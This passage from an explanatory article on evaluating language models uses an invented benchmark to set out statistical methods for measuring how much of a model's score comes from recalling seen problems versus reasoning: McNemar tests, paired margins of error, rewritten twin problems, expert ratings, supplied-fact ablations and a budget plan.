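Some software, such as the model-comparison program described in *evalci* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 15.0 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this correction because it makes the test too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios, the uncorrected test gave false alarms at most 5.4 per cent of the time, against a target of 5 per cent. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but with a split of 23 to 11 the uncorrected value would be 4.2 and the corrected one 3.6, on opposite sides of the threshold.

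The test doesn't show how large the drop is. For that, researchers need a margin of error:

1.96 × √((0.15 − 0.09<sup>2</sup>) ÷ 300) ≈ 0.043,

where 0.15 is the share of problems whose result changed (45 of 300) and 0.09 is the drop. The drop is therefore 9 points, give or take about 4. If researchers treated the originals and twins as two unrelated sets, the margin would be nearly 7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for this reason. He also warns that the usual margin is too small when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading benchmark, the correct margin was three times as large.

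A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some of the 45 results might have changed without any rewriting. The margin already allows for this, but repeated runs would reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs usually mattered more than the choice of questions. If variation between runs accounts for two thirds of the variance here, averaging five runs of each version would cut the margin from 4.3 to 2.9 points. That share may be different when comparing two versions of a problem instead of two models, so researchers should measure it directly.

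### How much of the drop comes from recall?

A drop of 9 points is realistic for recent models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones. On one class of questions, scores fell by around 10 per cent when the model had to draw an inference, and six models lost between 4.7 and 7.2 per cent on arithmetic. On another class, the changes ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 1.5 points.

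Rewriting may also have made the problems harder. Suppose people attempt a mix of originals and twins, never both versions of the same problem, and score 4 points lower on the twins. If the added difficulty affects the model equally, recall could explain only the remaining 5 points or so of its drop.

That figure is much less certain than the drop. If the estimate for people has a standard error of 3 points, as in the trial by Khouja and colleagues, recall could account for between 0 and about 12 points. That trial paid its 172 participants at least £7.63 each, or about £1,300 in total. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about nine times as many people and cost more than £12,000. The margin of error would still be almost 5 points, because the model's drop is uncertain too.

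A human control also needs problems that people often fail. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) reports that students' average scores ranged from 63 to 78 per cent across different wordings of the same problems. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), by contrast, two human evaluators averaged up to 99 per cent on both plain and disguised logic questions, while models did much worse on the disguised ones. The human result is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores so close to perfect can't reveal a small increase in difficulty.

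Researchers can also check the model's answers to the 36 twins it failed after solving the originals. Every twin has a new answer, so a model that gives the old one has probably recalled it. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a similar check, in which researchers changed questions to contradict their original meaning. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, still gave the original answer to 40 per cent of the changed questions in one benchmark. If the invented model gave the old answer to 15 of the 36 twins, recall would be hard to deny. If it never did, memorised answers would be an unlikely cause of its failures, though it might still have chosen its method from a familiar cue.

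### Which problems does the model fail?

Before anyone ran the model, two experts rated each original problem for background (how much specialist knowledge it needs) and novelty (how much the solver has to invent). Each combination of ratings has 75 problems.

| Problems solved | Low novelty | High novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low background | 72 of 75 | 54 of 75 | 126 of 150 (84%) |
| High background | 66 of 75 | 48 of 75 | 114 of 150 (76%) |
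| Total | 138 of 150 (92%) | 102 of 150 (68%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |

High novelty lowers the model's score by 24 points and high background lowers it by 8. Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so background might not matter at all. The two effects differ by 16 points, with a margin of about 13, so novelty fairly clearly matters more, but how much more is uncertain.

A second invented model also solves 240 problems, with the opposite pattern.

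| Problems solved | Low novelty | High novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low background | 72 of 75 | 66 of 75 | 138 of 150 (92%) |
| High background | 54 of 75 | 48 of 75 | 102 of 150 (68%) |
| Total | 126 of 150 (84%) | 114 of 150 (76%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |

High background now lowers the score by 24 points and high novelty by only 8. This model fails mostly where it lacks specialist knowledge, so its score depends more on breadth. A leaderboard would show 80 per cent for both models.

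Neither pattern is conclusive. The first model may fail novel problems because they also need longer calculations. A separate rating for calculation could reveal this. The second model may do well on novel problems because it already knows the ideas the experts thought it would have to invent.

### What do thinking time and facts add?

The first model solves 45 per cent of the originals when it has little time to think, and 84 per cent when it has its normal thinking time and a list of the facts each problem needs.

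Better recall could account for much of the 35-point gain from thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points.

Supplying the facts raises the number of solved problems by only 12, a fifth of the 60 that the model had failed, so missing knowledge seems to be a minor obstacle. *FinEval-KR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still failed about 7.5 per cent of finance problems when given the key knowledge, and concludes that reasoning might be the obstacle.

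Giving a model facts can help much more. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B facts taken from the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its score on GPQA rose from 35 to 47 per cent. Facts taken from its own reasoning didn't help. The researchers point out that DeepSeek's facts may have filled gaps in Qwen's knowledge or only narrowed its search for an answer.

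A small gain can also mislead, because the model may not use the facts it is given. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that models often failed to use supplied facts in their reasoning when those facts conflicted with what they had learned. This should be less of a problem with ordinary textbook facts, but researchers can still check whether the model's written reasoning mentions them.

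The most useful missing result is the model's score when it is given the facts but little time to think. If that score were 50 per cent, more thinking would add 34 points, which would suggest that the benchmark tests reasoning. If it were 78 per cent, more thinking would add only 6 points, which would suggest that the benchmark tests recall. The extra run would be cheap because it involves little thinking. Li and colleagues found that two OpenAI models cost about 5.8 times as much per question at high effort as at low effort.

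### The verdict

For the first model, the benchmark probably tests reasoning more than breadth. The model fails mainly on problems that need a new idea, and giving it the facts fixes few of its failures. It probably gained about 5 of its 80 points by recalling problems it had already seen, so its score on unfamiliar problems of the same kind and difficulty is better estimated at about 75 per cent, though anything from 68 to 80 would fit the results.

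The main doubt is about the 204 problems that the model solved in both versions. It didn't depend on memorised answers for these, but the twins keep the solution logic, so a method the model already knew would work on both. The ratings explain its failures better than its successes. A model could solve most problems through breadth of knowledge and fail the rest because it can't invent new methods.

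Experts could check this verdict by reading the model's working on 30 of the 102 high-novelty problems it solved and searching the literature for the key step in each. If they found most of the steps in print, the verdict would have to change. A score near 80 per cent when the model is given the facts but allowed little thinking would also count heavily against it. The verdict doesn't apply to the second model, whose failures depend mostly on background knowledge.

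### Reading the results together

| Result | What it supports | What else could produce it | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails mostly on items rated as novel | Reasoning limits the score | Those items are harder in other ways | Compare items with similar amounts of calculation |
| A corpus search finds an item, or the model recites it | The model has seen the item | It could have solved the item anyway | New items of matched difficulty |
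| The score is lower on new or held-out items | Familiarity raised the old score | The new items are harder | Run a model that has seen neither set |
| The score falls on rewritten items | The model relied on recall | Rewriting added work | Give people both versions, and look for old answers |
| The model does well on puzzles that need little knowledge | It can infer new rules | It practised on similar puzzles | Change the format of the puzzles |
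| More thinking time raises the score | The items take several steps | Thinking helped the model recall facts | Supply the facts and vary the thinking time again |
| Supplied facts barely help | Knowledge isn't the main obstacle | The model didn't use the facts | Check its working for them |
| Experts find the working sound | The model can justify its answer | It recalled the answer or the argument | Search the literature, then test a rewritten item |
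| The model solves an open problem | It found something new | Most of the solution was already in print | Have specialists search the literature |
| The model also does well on a second task | The ability carries over | Both tasks reward the same knowledge | Choose a task that needs different knowledge |

### Where to start on a small budget

The number of rewritten pairs determines how small a drop researchers can detect. Miller gives a formula for this. To detect a drop of size *δ* four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they need about

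*n* = 7.85 × *v* ÷ *δ*<sup>2</sup>

pairs, where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two versions. In the invented benchmark *v* is about 0.14, so a drop of 9 points needs about 140 pairs and a drop of 5 points needs about 440. When money is short, a sensible order is:

1. Sort the existing results by publication date, and by whether the developer had access to the items. This costs almost nothing.
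2. Rewrite a random sample of about 140 items, run both versions several times, and look for old answers among the new mistakes.
3. Have an expert list the facts needed for 50 of those items. Run the model with and without the facts, at both lengths of thinking. Fifty items are enough to tell gains as different as 34 and 6 points apart.
4. Have two experts rate the sample. At ten minutes an item, 140 items take about 47 hours of expert time.
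5. Pay for a human control only if the drop on rewritten items is large enough to affect the verdict.

If the training corpus is closed, researchers should start with a recitation probe, which is cheap, then spend most of their budget on rewritten items and items published after the model's training cutoff.

The probe can also sort items into familiar and unfamiliar. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on medical questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not. The gap grew to 14.5 points when the researchers removed the answer choices. Well-known questions may be easier, which could explain part of the gap, so researchers should compare familiar and unfamiliar items with the same expert ratings.
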